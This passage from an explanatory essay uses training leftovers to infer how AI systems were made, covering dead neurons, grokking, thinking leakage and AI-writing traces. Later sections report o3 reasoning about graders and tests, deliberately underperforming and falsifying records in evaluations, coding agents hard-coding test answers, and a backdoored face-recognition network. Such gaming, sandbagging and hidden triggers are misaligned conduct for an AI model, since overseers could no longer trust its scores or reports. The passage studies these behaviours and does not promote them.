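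The rerun also doesn't cover R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained this model with reward and no prior examples of reasoning, and reported that its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek provided readable examples first and added a reward for keeping to one language. Meta's researchers saw gibberish decline early in reward training, because it usually lowered the score, and sometimes increase later, when attempts that contained it succeeded. This is the same mechanism as in the "Good question" example, observed in a real training run, but it doesn't show whether the gibberish was useless.

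### The repeated words in o3

OpenAI's o3 repeats words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" in its reasoning, often where they make no sense. In one set of tests, the string "they parted disclaim marinade" appeared 100 times. Some uses are meaningful, as when o3 writes that a developer's instruction "overshadows" a user's, apparently meaning "overrides".

Evidence from o3 suggests that outcome reward is not the main source of these repeated words. It could contribute, because a model may slip into repetition on a hard problem and still reach the right answer, and the reward then reinforces the repetition with everything else. But Bronson Schoen, who studied versions of o3 from before its safety training, reports that extreme repetition was much rarer in them. OpenAI's safety training had the model imitate examples of reasoning, so it acted on the text directly and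 not only through the outcome. Nobody has shown why safety training would produce the repetition.

Reward training also gave some of o3's words new meanings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common during that stage and increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model. A reader could work out this meaning only by comparing many examples, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every odd word in o3's reasoning as a leftover.

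Users have put the repeated words into prompts to test whether they do anything. One found that o3 ignored them but commented on other random words. A second user tried the same random words and got a much weaker reaction. Both saw only summaries of o3's reasoning, and a word in a prompt may not affect the model as it does in the model's own reasoning. A proper ablation would remove the words from o3's reasoning as it writes and compare the answers, but outsiders can't do this because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. They could test its open model, gpt-oss-120b, but that model doesn't repeat words this way.

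## Dead neurons and other idle parts of neural networks

The networks that write chains of thought also contain idle parts. Training makes a useless sentence less likely when it appears in a failed attempt, but leaves some neurons entirely uncorrected.

### How a neuron dies

One common kind of neuron, the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), outputs

max(0, wx + b),

where x is the input, w is a weight and b is an adjustable constant called the bias. Suppose w = 1, b = −5 and the inputs run from 0 to 4. Then wx + b lies between −5 and −1, so the output is always zero. A slightly higher or lower w or b still gives zero, so the loss doesn't change and both gradients are zero. Gradient descent therefore never moves either number. A neuron that outputs zero on every input tried is a *dead neuron*.

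An input of 6 would give an output of 1, and the gradient would no longer be zero. The neuron is stuck only while its inputs stay in the old range, and in a deep network they may drift far enough to make it active again, because they come from earlier layers that are still changing.

According to *Prox* (2026), gated designs have largely replaced ReLU in current language models, and the most widely used is SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplies the result by the other sum. SiLU gives about −0.03 at z = −5 and −0.27 at z = −1. Because the neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, researchers need a threshold to define which neurons are dead. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count such a neuron as dead if its output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on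 the whole dataset.

Any threshold is a matter of judgement, because the rest of the network receives the neuron's output multiplied by its outgoing weights. An output of 0.05 with large weights can affect the network more than an output of 5 with weights close to zero.

### Dead neurons in language models

The best-known count of dead neurons is for OPT, a family of ReLU models that Meta released in 2022. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran the models on over 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, forum posts and other text. In the largest model, OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons in some layers never fired. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

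Voita and colleagues caution that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. This is plausible because many live neurons in the same layers are very specialised. OPT-66B has 5,351 neurons that respond to only a few tokens each, usually variants of one word, such as "weather". By the rule of three, a neuron that does not fire on any of 20 million tokens could still fire on one token in about 7 million, or about 150,000 times in a trillion tokens.

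Inactivity on a single input is even weaker evidence that a neuron is dead. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave a model the same questions in ten languages. Of the neurons that were inactive for one question in every language, fewer than 10% were inactive for all the questions.

Newer models give very different counts:

| Model | Part examined | Dead neurons | Test for a dead neuron |
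|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Some early layers | Over 70% | Output always zero |
| OPT-6.7B | First layer | 23% | Output always zero |
| Phi-2 | First layer | 21.5% | Output always within 0.1 of zero |
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5 | First layer | 0.05% or less | Output always within 0.1 of zero |
| Rnj-1 | All layers | 1.1% | Weak output and weak updates |
| Laguna-XS.2 | First layer | 28.6% | Weak output and weak updates |

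The three rows from OPT-6.7B to Qwen 2.5 come from Singh and Sajjad, who found almost no dead neurons in the middle and last layers of any of those models. The last two rows come from *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026), which calls its counts preliminary. In Rnj-1, most of the dead neurons were in the first ten layers. Nearly all of them (99.8%) were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike, so they were probably not specialized for one of those subjects.

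Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Both models were trained with Muon, which rebalances the changes to a whole weight matrix at once. In a layer with more neurons than inputs, this can still leave some neurons with tiny changes. A neuron that learns little contributes little, so its next gradient is small too. When Dewulf and colleagues changed every neuron in their own models by an equal amount, the dead neurons disappeared and the models predicted text better.

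Gating alone does not explain why Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen have few dead neurons, because Rnj-1 is gated too. The two studies also used different tests, so the differences in the table could come from the optimiser, the counting method or both. Running both tests on the same models would help separate these effects.

Developers can also produce dead neurons knowingly. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on neuron outputs during training, so that most outputs are zero and the model needs less computation. At the recommended penalty strength, over 30% of neurons were dead. That count covers only about a million tokens at a time, so it probably includes some neurons that do activate, but rarely.

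### Dormant neurons and moving targets

Researchers who study reinforcement learning call a neuron *dormant* if its output is small compared with the rest of its layer, which is a looser idea than a dormant part that acts only on rare inputs. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron the score

score = (its average absolute output) / (the mean of that average over its layer),

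and call it dormant if the score is at or below a threshold τ. If four neurons have average outputs of 2, 1.98, 0.02 and 0, the mean is 1 and the scores are the same four numbers. With τ = 0.1 the last two are dormant, and with τ = 0 only the last one is.

Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons accumulate in networks that learn to play video games. These networks predict how much reward each move will eventually bring. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of future reward, so the target changes as the network learns.

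To test whether moving targets were responsible, they trained an ordinary image classifier. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training. When they periodically reshuffled the labels, the number rose, with a jump at each reshuffle. They also trained game-playing networks on a fixed set of recorded games. Dormant neurons still accumulated, but not when the targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

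A single ReLU neuron shows how this could happen. Suppose w = 1 and b = 0, so the neuron correctly outputs 4 for an input of 4, and then the target for that input changes to 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 4 × 4 = 16 for w and 4 for b. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives w = −0.6 and b = −0.4, and the neuron now outputs zero for every input of 0 or more. If the target changes back to 4, the gradient is zero, so w and b stay the same. Each change of target can kill some neurons in this way, and few of them become active again.

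Removing the dormant neurons did not affect how well the networks played, so they were inert in the usual sense, but they still seemed to matter for learning. A network with many dormant neurons got worse when Sokar and colleagues trained it to imitate a better player, while a freshly initialised one improved steadily. Their remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first. Networks trained with ReDo learned to play better.

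### Losing the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Researchers first attributed it to dormant neurons, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), which finds that the loss is milder when the task changes gradually. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) lists other suspected causes, including growing weights and neurons whose outputs increasingly overlap.

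Recycling dormant neurons does not always help. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, trained image classifiers on a growing list of categories. Ordinary training left 50% of the neurons dormant, while ReDo, a recycling method, left 62% dormant and gave lower accuracy.

On a different series of image tasks, ReDo removed most of the silent neurons but left many that fired on nearly every input. A ReLU neuron that always fires outputs wx + b, a linear function of its input, so it adds no nonlinearity to the network. Robine and colleagues track the share of inputs on which each neuron fires and adjust its threshold when that share gets too low or too high. This matched or beat the methods that reset neurons. But the most accurate network on the second series had firing rates spread from 0% to 100%, and forcing them all towards 50% made the network worse.

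Language models lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens of each language per round. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Models of every size eventually learned more slowly, and doubling a model's size made the decline begin only about 1.8 times later. Three of the smaller models also declined when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task.

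Dormant neurons explained little of the models' loss of ability to learn. In the model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the neurons in one layer became dormant. But the model with 12 million weights lost more of its ability to learn, even though its share of dormant neurons did not rise after the fifth round. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues add that in models like these, which don't use ReLU, a dormant neuron contributes comparatively little but isn't switched off.

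### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

To interpret a network's activations, researchers often train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on them. It approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each entry, or *feature*, corresponds to one concept. A dead feature never activates, so it wastes a place in the dictionary.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical autoencoders on many networks. Almost no features were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

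Most of the dead features were dead before training began. Suppose one of the network's activations is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose random starting weight for that activation is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input and always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the feature gets −10, which the other activations can't offset, so it never fires.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the size of the average activation vector divided by the size of the typical variation around it. For autoencoders with ReLU features and 100,000 test inputs, they derive

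share of features dead at the start = Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share is about 0.001% at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50%. It can go much higher in autoencoders that keep only the strongest few features for each input, because the same features win every time.

Subtracting the average activation before training removes the cause. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Those features were by-products of how the autoencoder was set up rather than vestigial, since they had never helped.

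Another remedy trains the dead features to reproduce whatever the live ones miss. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies autoencoders to medical search, this cut the share of dead features from 29% to 0.4% in one setting. But Simon and colleagues found that it left at least 75% dead in their worst cases. Counting within a single batch often labels rare features as dead, so *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts over 10 to 50 million tokens.

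### Removable layers and connections

Transformer layers all add to one shared list of numbers, so the later layers can still run when one is removed. Voita and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2021 in which dropping or reordering layers made little difference to performance. Later layers can compensate for a missing one, so these results don't prove that the layers were idle.

A layer of mostly dormant neurons may still be needed. The dormancy score compares neurons only with others in the same layer, so a score near zero for 95% of them may mean that the other 5% have very large outputs. Deleting the whole layer would directly test whether it is needed.

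Whether a larger part can be removed also depends on what is measured. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. When they removed the connection that carries information past its block of neurons, accuracy stayed the same but the loss nearly quadrupled, although it was still under one millionth.

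### When weight decay removes idle weights

Gradient descent alone leaves a dead neuron's weights in place. *Weight decay*, a common addition to training, pulls every weight towards zero. In its *decoupled* form, each step multiplies the weight by

1 − (learning rate × decay)

and then makes the usual change based on the gradient. If the gradient is zero, only the multiplication remains. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, so the weight halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to a thousandth of its size in about 69,000. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which slows the decay, so a weight that becomes idle late may hardly shrink.

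Robine and colleagues found that, across eight training methods, image classifiers with more dormant neurons tended to have smaller weights.

Weight decay rarely revives a dead neuron. If a dead neuron has w = 1 and b = −5, shrinking both by the same factor brings wx + b closer to zero but never above it. Decay can revive a neuron if it applies to weights but not biases. For example, a neuron with w = −3, b = 2 and inputs from 1 to 4 is dead, but it starts to fire once decay brings w above −2.

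An older, *coupled* form of weight decay adds decay × weight to the gradient. This can shrink idle weights much faster with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If the decay term is the whole gradient, the division leaves about 1, so the weight shrinks by roughly the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 shrinks to roughly zero in about 100 steps.

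The coupled form also removes neurons that could have been useful. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained a language model with 30 million weights on children's stories. They called a neuron nearly unused if the overall size of its outgoing weights was less than a tenth of the layer's average. Coupled decay left 24% of neurons nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for decoupled decay. When they kept the coupled form but gave neurons with small gradients less decay, the share fell to 1.3% and the model predicted text slightly better. Most of the 24% could therefore have helped with the task, but the decay had overpowered their gradients.

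### The cleanup phase of grokking

Weight decay can also remove a mechanism that once worked. The clearest example is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns to handle new ones.

Nanda and colleagues trained their small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represents each number as an angle, so adding numbers becomes rotating around a circle, and adding 113 leads back to the same point. It does this at five speeds of rotation, or frequencies.

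Knowing the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure the two mechanisms separately. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how well it did without the rotation method, and then kept only those frequencies to see how well the method did alone. Training had three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network learned the training pairs but failed on new ones |
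| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method developed, with little visible improvement on new pairs |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised solution disappeared, and the network began to solve new pairs |

The network could use the rotation method well before its test results improved, but interference from the memorised solution hid this. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains why weight decay favours a general method like this one over memorisation. Both can answer the training questions, but the general method needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Once the general method works, the memorised solution adds little and increases the weight-decay penalty.

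Weight decay also acts at about the right speed to explain the cleanup. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so a weight with no gradient would halve in about 690 steps and shrink to 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of cleanup. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds that weight decay becomes the dominant force late in training.

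During the overlap, the memorised solution was vestigial because it had once produced the right answers but the network no longer needed it. The cleanup left some harmful residue, since the finished network's loss fell by 70% when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies from its output.

Weight decay can favour memorisation over a general method. If a network that has grokked continues training on far fewer examples, memorising them can require smaller weights than the general method, and the network may lose its ability to solve new cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the efficiency theory predicted this reversal, called *ungrokking*, before experiments confirmed it.

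### What idle neurons show about training

The number of idle neurons can depend on the optimiser as well as the task. Sager and colleagues trained networks on a similar addition problem with remainders. With Adam and coupled decay, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer were nearly unused. When they gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, none were. Both networks used the same rotation method, and their accuracy on new pairs differed by only about two percentage points. The optimiser therefore caused the idleness in a third of the layer, which doesn't show that addition needed only the other two thirds.

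Those idle neurons later helped the network learn subtraction. It took 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the network that used every neuron and 1,410 for one starting from scratch. In a separate comparison, removing the nearly unused neurons left accuracy at addition unchanged but slowed the learning of subtraction from 652 epochs to 1,204. The idle neurons gave no such advantage on multiplication, which needs different frequencies.

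This need not contradict the finding that dormant neurons make learning harder, because the two kinds of neuron differ. A neuron with tiny outgoing weights may still respond to its inputs, so those weights have a gradient and can grow again, much as a mutation can reconnect an idle node in Cartesian genetic programming. A dead ReLU neuron has no gradient for either its incoming or outgoing weights.

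A finished network doesn't directly show whether a dead neuron ever worked. The neuron may never have fired, or it may have died during training, which would make it vestigial if it had been useful. Copies of the network saved during training would show which happened. Without them, the size of the neuron's weights gives a rough clue. If training used decoupled weight decay and the weights are far smaller than those of neighbouring neurons, the neuron probably died long before training ended. Weights of normal size are harder to interpret, because the neuron may have died late in training or the training may have used little decay.

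## What leftovers reveal about how an artifact was made

Very small weights suggest that a dead neuron died early in training, because an early death often leads to such weights and a late one rarely does. The same reasoning applies to a stray line of code or an odd word. For two possible histories of an artifact, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A over B after seeing the leftover = odds before × P(leftover | A) / P(leftover | B),

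where P(leftover | A) is the probability that history A would produce the leftover. The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*.

Suppose a taxi firm owns many functions like `fare`. Its programmers copied a quarter of them from an old receipt program and wrote the rest from scratch, so the odds that any one function is a copy are 1 to 3. The percentages of functions with each leftover are invented:

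| Leftover | Copied functions with it | New functions with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the function is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unused variable | 40% | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| An unused variable named `receipt_no` | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 87% |

Unused variables are equally common in copied and new functions, so finding one leaves the chance that a function was copied at 25%. Deleted lines that return in evolved programs are similarly weak evidence, since either a model's habits or a narrow range of sensible values could bring them back.

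The name `receipt_no` is strong evidence that a function was copied, but its absence is hardly evidence that the function is new. The name is missing from 98% of copies and 99.9% of new functions, so not finding it lowers the chance of copying only from 25% to 24.6%.

A second leftover strengthens the case only if it adds information. If `receipt_no` and `receipt_date` are always copied in the same block, a reader who has found one learns nothing more from the other, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice.

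### A closing tag with nothing to close

The Qwen3 language models can answer in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing thinking tag, then gives its answer. In non-thinking mode, the software that formats the prompt inserts an empty pair of these tags, and the model answers directly.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems in non-thinking mode, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as frequent.

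Training might have taught the model new ways to solve problems, or it might have partly reactivated the thinking mode the model already had. Zhu and colleagues call this reactivation *thinking leakage*. Longer responses with more second thoughts are weak evidence for leakage, because a model learning to reason better for the first time would probably write them too.

A stray tag turned out to be more informative. Zhu and colleagues took the change that training had made to the weights, ΔW, and multiplied it by a factor c before adding it to the original weights W₀:

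new weights = W₀ + c × ΔW.

With c = 1, this is the trained model. With larger values, the model began to write the tag that closes a thinking block, though it had never opened one:

| c | Responses with the closing tag | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 69% |
| 3 | 51% | 72% |
| 4 | 54% | 61% |

The prompt did not require the tag, because the empty block was already closed, and the reward did not depend on it. The original model never wrote the tag in 1,260 non-thinking responses, so by the rule of three, it probably wrote the tag less than 0.24% of the time.

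The tag also appeared about where it does in thinking mode. Across all the scaled models, 443 responses contained it, each exactly once, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode. The text after the tag most often began "To solve the problem, we are given", which is also the most common opening of the final answer in thinking mode. If scaling had merely damaged the model, the tag could have appeared anywhere.

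Zhu and colleagues call the scaling exploratory because large values of c push the weights far outside the range that training reached. The trained model did not write the tag, so this leftover became visible only after they amplified the change that training made to the weights. Scaling a change of similar size from training on an unrelated task would show whether the tag is specific to the original task.

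Zhu and colleagues tested the trained model without scaling it. They used the original model to find eight directions in each layer's activations that separate its two modes. While the trained model was writing, they reset its activations along those directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, compared with 19% for the original model, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting eight directions with high variance removed only 22% of the gain, and resetting eight random directions removed none. In the opposite experiment, they gave the original model the trained model's values, and it gained half of the improvement.

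The change also traces to particular attention heads. Stopping the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from reading it moved the original model's activations 78% of the way towards thinking mode. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved them 3% of the way. Copying one head's output from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift caused by training, and that head was among the top 0.2% for attention to the empty block.

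Zhu and colleagues also scored the text with a likelihood ratio. They compared each token's probability under the original model's thinking mode with its probability under non-thinking mode. The ratios multiply across tokens, so if each token were 8% more likely in thinking mode, a 100-token passage would be about 2,200 times more likely. In 94% of comparisons, the trained model's response looked more like thinking mode than a non-thinking response from the original model did.

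The reward probably favoured this style because it correlated with correct answers. Among attempts at the same question, correct ones resembled thinking mode slightly more than wrong ones. One training step on such attempts moved the model towards thinking mode, but the same step with the advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly away. The closing tag, which earned no reward, is best described as a by-product of the shift towards thinking mode. But a quarter of the gain remained after the reset, so training may also have taught the model something new.

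### Talk of graders in o3

Zhu and colleagues had to infer what training had reactivated. OpenAI could observe a different leftover as it developed, because it had copies of o3 saved during training. Its researchers studied *metagaming*, reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that are not part of the task as described. For example, when the model was told to answer questions without using code, it considered whether anyone would notice if it did.

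The researchers tracked a model through a stage of capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but general references to graders became more common on both kinds of test.

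In a task that tempts the model to falsify a treatment plant's records, talk of oversight became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase doesn't seem to come from the model simply writing more. A fixed verbal habit doesn't explain it well either. In one test, the model learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its talk of being tested increased over training in this version, but not in the version where a low score would stop deployment.

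The saved copies also show that the model increasingly used "aggregator", like "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it. It used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation, and in five of the tests it used the name more often than "OpenAI". This shows that the model used the word loosely, but not that the word's meaning changed during training. A reader who found "Redwood" in the reasoning could not conclude that the model thought Redwood Research had written the test.

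Later alignment training did not reliably remove the talk of graders. On an impossible coding task, the share of responses with metagaming fell only from 62% to 58%. On the test that gave the model a reason to do badly, metagaming rose from 24% to 55%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 2% to 11%. On the falsified records, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. The model may have stopped reasoning about graders there, or it may only have stopped writing that reasoning down. The drop in metagaming doesn't show which happened, and OpenAI is still working on ways to tell.

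Some of this text affects what the model does. In earlier work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, OpenAI found that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" influenced how often o3 misbehaved.

Even a full set of saved copies of the model shows only when the talk appeared, not which rewards produced it. OpenAI suggests that guessing what a grader wants is useful across many training tasks. Researchers could test this by training the same model on tasks where such guesses cannot raise the reward and checking whether the talk still grows.

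### Answers copied from the tests

Generated code sometimes contains the answers to the tests that judge it. If the tests for `fare` cover rides of 10 and 4 kilometres, this version passes:

```python
def fare(km, code):
    if km == 10:
        return 23
    if km == 4:
        return 11
    return 3 * km        # wrong for most other distances
```

Someone working only from the pricing rule would have little reason to write the two special cases. These cases have no effect on other distances, but they suggest that the writer knew the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this *visible-test overfitting*, a term it also applies to code that looks for particular file names or strings from the tests.

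*TestJack* (2026), a method for checking coding benchmarks, offers a way to search for such code. It lists the numbers and strings in the new code, finds those that also appear in the tests, and has a person judge each match. A shared 0 or standard error message is usually harmless, since legitimate code contains them too. An unusual checksum or an exact expected output is much harder to explain unless whoever wrote the code knew the tests.

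The branch may still not show where the answer came from. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes models that open the test file from models that copy a worked example in the problem statement. Both kinds of model can produce the same line of code. A judge could usually tell them apart from a log of the files the model opened, but not from the problem and the finished code alone.

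*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how often coding agents write such answers into their programs. Three commercial agents received 154 hard programming problems, along with a file containing most of the tests. Nine of the problems were faulty. Some had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one.

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 faulty problems |
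|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 (22%) |

In this set, the odds that a problem was faulty were 9 to 145. Across all the agents, hard-coded answers appeared in 9 of 27 attempts at faulty problems and 4 of 435 attempts at sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 36. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a hard-coded answer came from a faulty problem rather than a sound one were therefore 9 to 4. The numbers are small, but they give some reason to check the test before drawing conclusions about how a developer trained the model.

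In 2026, Gabor and colleagues added results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using a single set-up. They found no significant overall trend over time. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but those models also solved more of the problems, so they may still hard-code answers on harder problems.

How researchers count hard-coded solutions also affects the result. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts them only among programs that pass the visible tests, because a model that failed everything would otherwise seem honest. But Gabor and colleagues found that at least two of Claude's three hard-coded programs on sound problems failed even the visible tests. Claude often added a few known answers and then tried to write a proper solution too. If the proper solution works, the special cases become vestigial, because removing them doesn't change the results.

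Another leftover was a missing testing script, which Gemini deleted in six cases after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues suggest that training had taught Gemini to clean up its own test files. Because all six programs were correct, that explanation fits better than an attempt to hide cheating, but it remains a guess without evidence from the training itself.

### Chatbot markup in published text

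Text copied from a chatbot can contain traces of the chatbot's software. ChatGPT sometimes leaves the string "oaicite", from its internal citation format, and since February 2025 it has also left "turn0search0", according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. Text pasted from Google's Gemini can keep highlighting that is apparently left over from a feature that marks sentences for checking. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing treats exposed citation code as an unambiguous sign. A person writing unaided would almost never produce such code, so its presence is very strong evidence of chatbot use, although most chatbot text contains none.

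Punctuation is much weaker evidence. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) examined the discussion sections of medical preprints. Among the 57 papers from 2025 that declared no use of AI, about 25% contained an em-dash. The share was higher among papers that declared AI use, but still below 50%. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 2, although errors in identifying the declarations may have made the difference look smaller than it was.

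With such a weak sign, the starting odds matter more than the evidence. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations of AI use in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Many authors do not declare AI use, so these figures are lower bounds. If an em-dash has a likelihood ratio of 2, it raises a starting chance of 3.7% to about 7%, but if the true starting chance is 40%, it raises it to 57%. The ratio also changes over time, because some developers have made their newer chatbots avoid em-dashes.

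Even strong evidence of AI use may apply to only part of a text. ChatGPT often adds a tracking label such as `utm_source=openai` to the links it provides. The label is nearly conclusive evidence that ChatGPT supplied the link, but the author may have written the text and used the chatbot only to find a source. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) reports a ChatGPT label on a real reference in a paper whose authors had declared using AI only for help with grammar. A Google Scholar search for such links returned nearly 17,000 results.

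Bienz and colleagues also looked for references to works that did not exist as cited. They found none in the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences, but 38 across 13 of the 353 papers in the 2025 proceedings. The increase suggests chatbot use, though they could not prove that a chatbot had produced any particular reference.

### Inherited leftovers, faulty tools and chosen examples

A false reference invented by a chatbot can end up in papers written without AI. Once one paper prints the reference, databases such as Google Scholar may list it, and another author may copy it from there. Tracking labels can spread in the same way, because Google has occasionally indexed links that contain them. As more people copy a leftover, it becomes less useful for identifying how any one text was made.

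A model trained on an older model's answers may also learn that model's stray phrases along with its methods. A phrase could therefore appear in the new model because it once accompanied success in the older model's training, even though the new model's own training never rewarded it. Searching the training answers for the phrase would help to identify its source, but outsiders rarely have access to them. People also pick up habits from chatbots, which makes those habits weaker evidence of machine writing.

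Faults in other software can leave similar traces. The garbled reasoning that seemed to reveal something about R1's training probably came from a faulty host. On Wikipedia, a problem with an editing tool between 2018 and 2023 caused editors to accidentally insert irrelevant medical references, including a paper on rat livers in a list of Disney television films. Such references look like a chatbot's inventions, but many were added before ChatGPT was released.

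The way people collect examples can be just as misleading. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed 500 papers, most of them found by searching for typical chatbot phrases. "Certainly, here" or a close variant appeared in 32% of them. That is not the share of AI-assisted papers that contain the phrase, because papers without a telltale phrase had little chance of being collected. About 7% of the papers carried dates well before ChatGPT's release. Some publishers may have given false dates, or some of the phrases may have had another origin.

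Odd passages from a model's reasoning, such as o3's repeated words, attract attention because they are odd. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of training produces a strange sentence in 1 response out of 10,000 and another in 1 out of 100,000. Finding the sentence in a single random response favours the first kind by 10 to 1. But if users read a million responses and publish the strangest, the chance that at least one contains the sentence is above 99.99% for both kinds. A published example then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence of which training was used.

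Counting in a random sample avoids this problem. OpenAI searched samples of real use for metagaming, confirmed the matches by hand, and found it in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. At the Codex rate, a million conversations would contain about a hundred examples, enough to fill a long article and make a rare behavior look typical.

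## When a quiet part hides a behaviour

A dead neuron outputs zero on every photograph in a test set. So does a neuron that responds only to a particular pair of sunglasses, if nobody in the photographs wears them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studied a face-recognition network with neurons of the second kind. The network had learned to recognise 1,283 people and was right on 97.8% of ordinary photographs, but whenever anyone wore the sunglasses, it identified the wearer as one particular person.

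The sunglasses are a backdoor trigger. Whoever controls a network's training can teach it to respond to such a trigger, and a customer who receives only the finished network has no list of triggers to check.

Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s − 5), where s measures how closely a picture matches the sunglasses. With invented numbers, ordinary photographs give s between 0 and 4, and the sunglasses give 9:

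| | Dead neuron | Sunglasses neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output on ordinary photographs | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it, on ordinary photographs | None | None |
| Gradient in further training on ordinary photographs | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the sunglasses | 0 | 4 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two neurons. A tester can't fill in that row without the sunglasses, so more photographs of the same kind won't help.

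### Fine-Pruning

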